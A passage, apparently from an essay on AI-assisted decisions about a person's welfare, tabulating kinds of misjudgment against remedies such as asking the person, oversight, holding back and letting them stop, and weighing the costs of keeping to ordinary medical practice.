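| Not knowing one person's tastes | Corrects it | Catches many mistakes | Little help | Corrects it |
| Underestimating severe pain | Works if the person is in pain now and can say so | Fails if whoever decides makes the same mistake | Limits the harm | Works if the person can stop |
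| Expecting a benefit to last too long | Little help | Little help | Limits the harm | Works once the benefit has faded |
| Overlooking part of a person's life | Works if the person mentions it | Works if the plan shows the loss | Helps if ordinary options protect it | Works if the person notices the loss |
| Misjudging a rare option badly | Works only if someone asks about that option | Works if the danger is visible | Limits how often it happens | Fails if the harm is permanent |
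| Misjudging a life nobody has lived | Answers are guesses | Decisions are guesses | Avoids such lives | Fails if the life changes what the person wants |

Of these remedies, only holding back works when nobody notices the error. It is also the only one available for the father, apart from his daughter's veto on his behalf, which could be mistaken. If the system held back by choosing only among treatments his doctors already use, it could still choose the wrong one, but it would be unlikely to do anything horrific to him.

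Some people lose more from this caution than others. A system that keeps to ordinary practice will never offer an unusual option. A patient with several good treatments loses little as a result, but a patient whose illness has no effective treatment has the most to gain from such an option.
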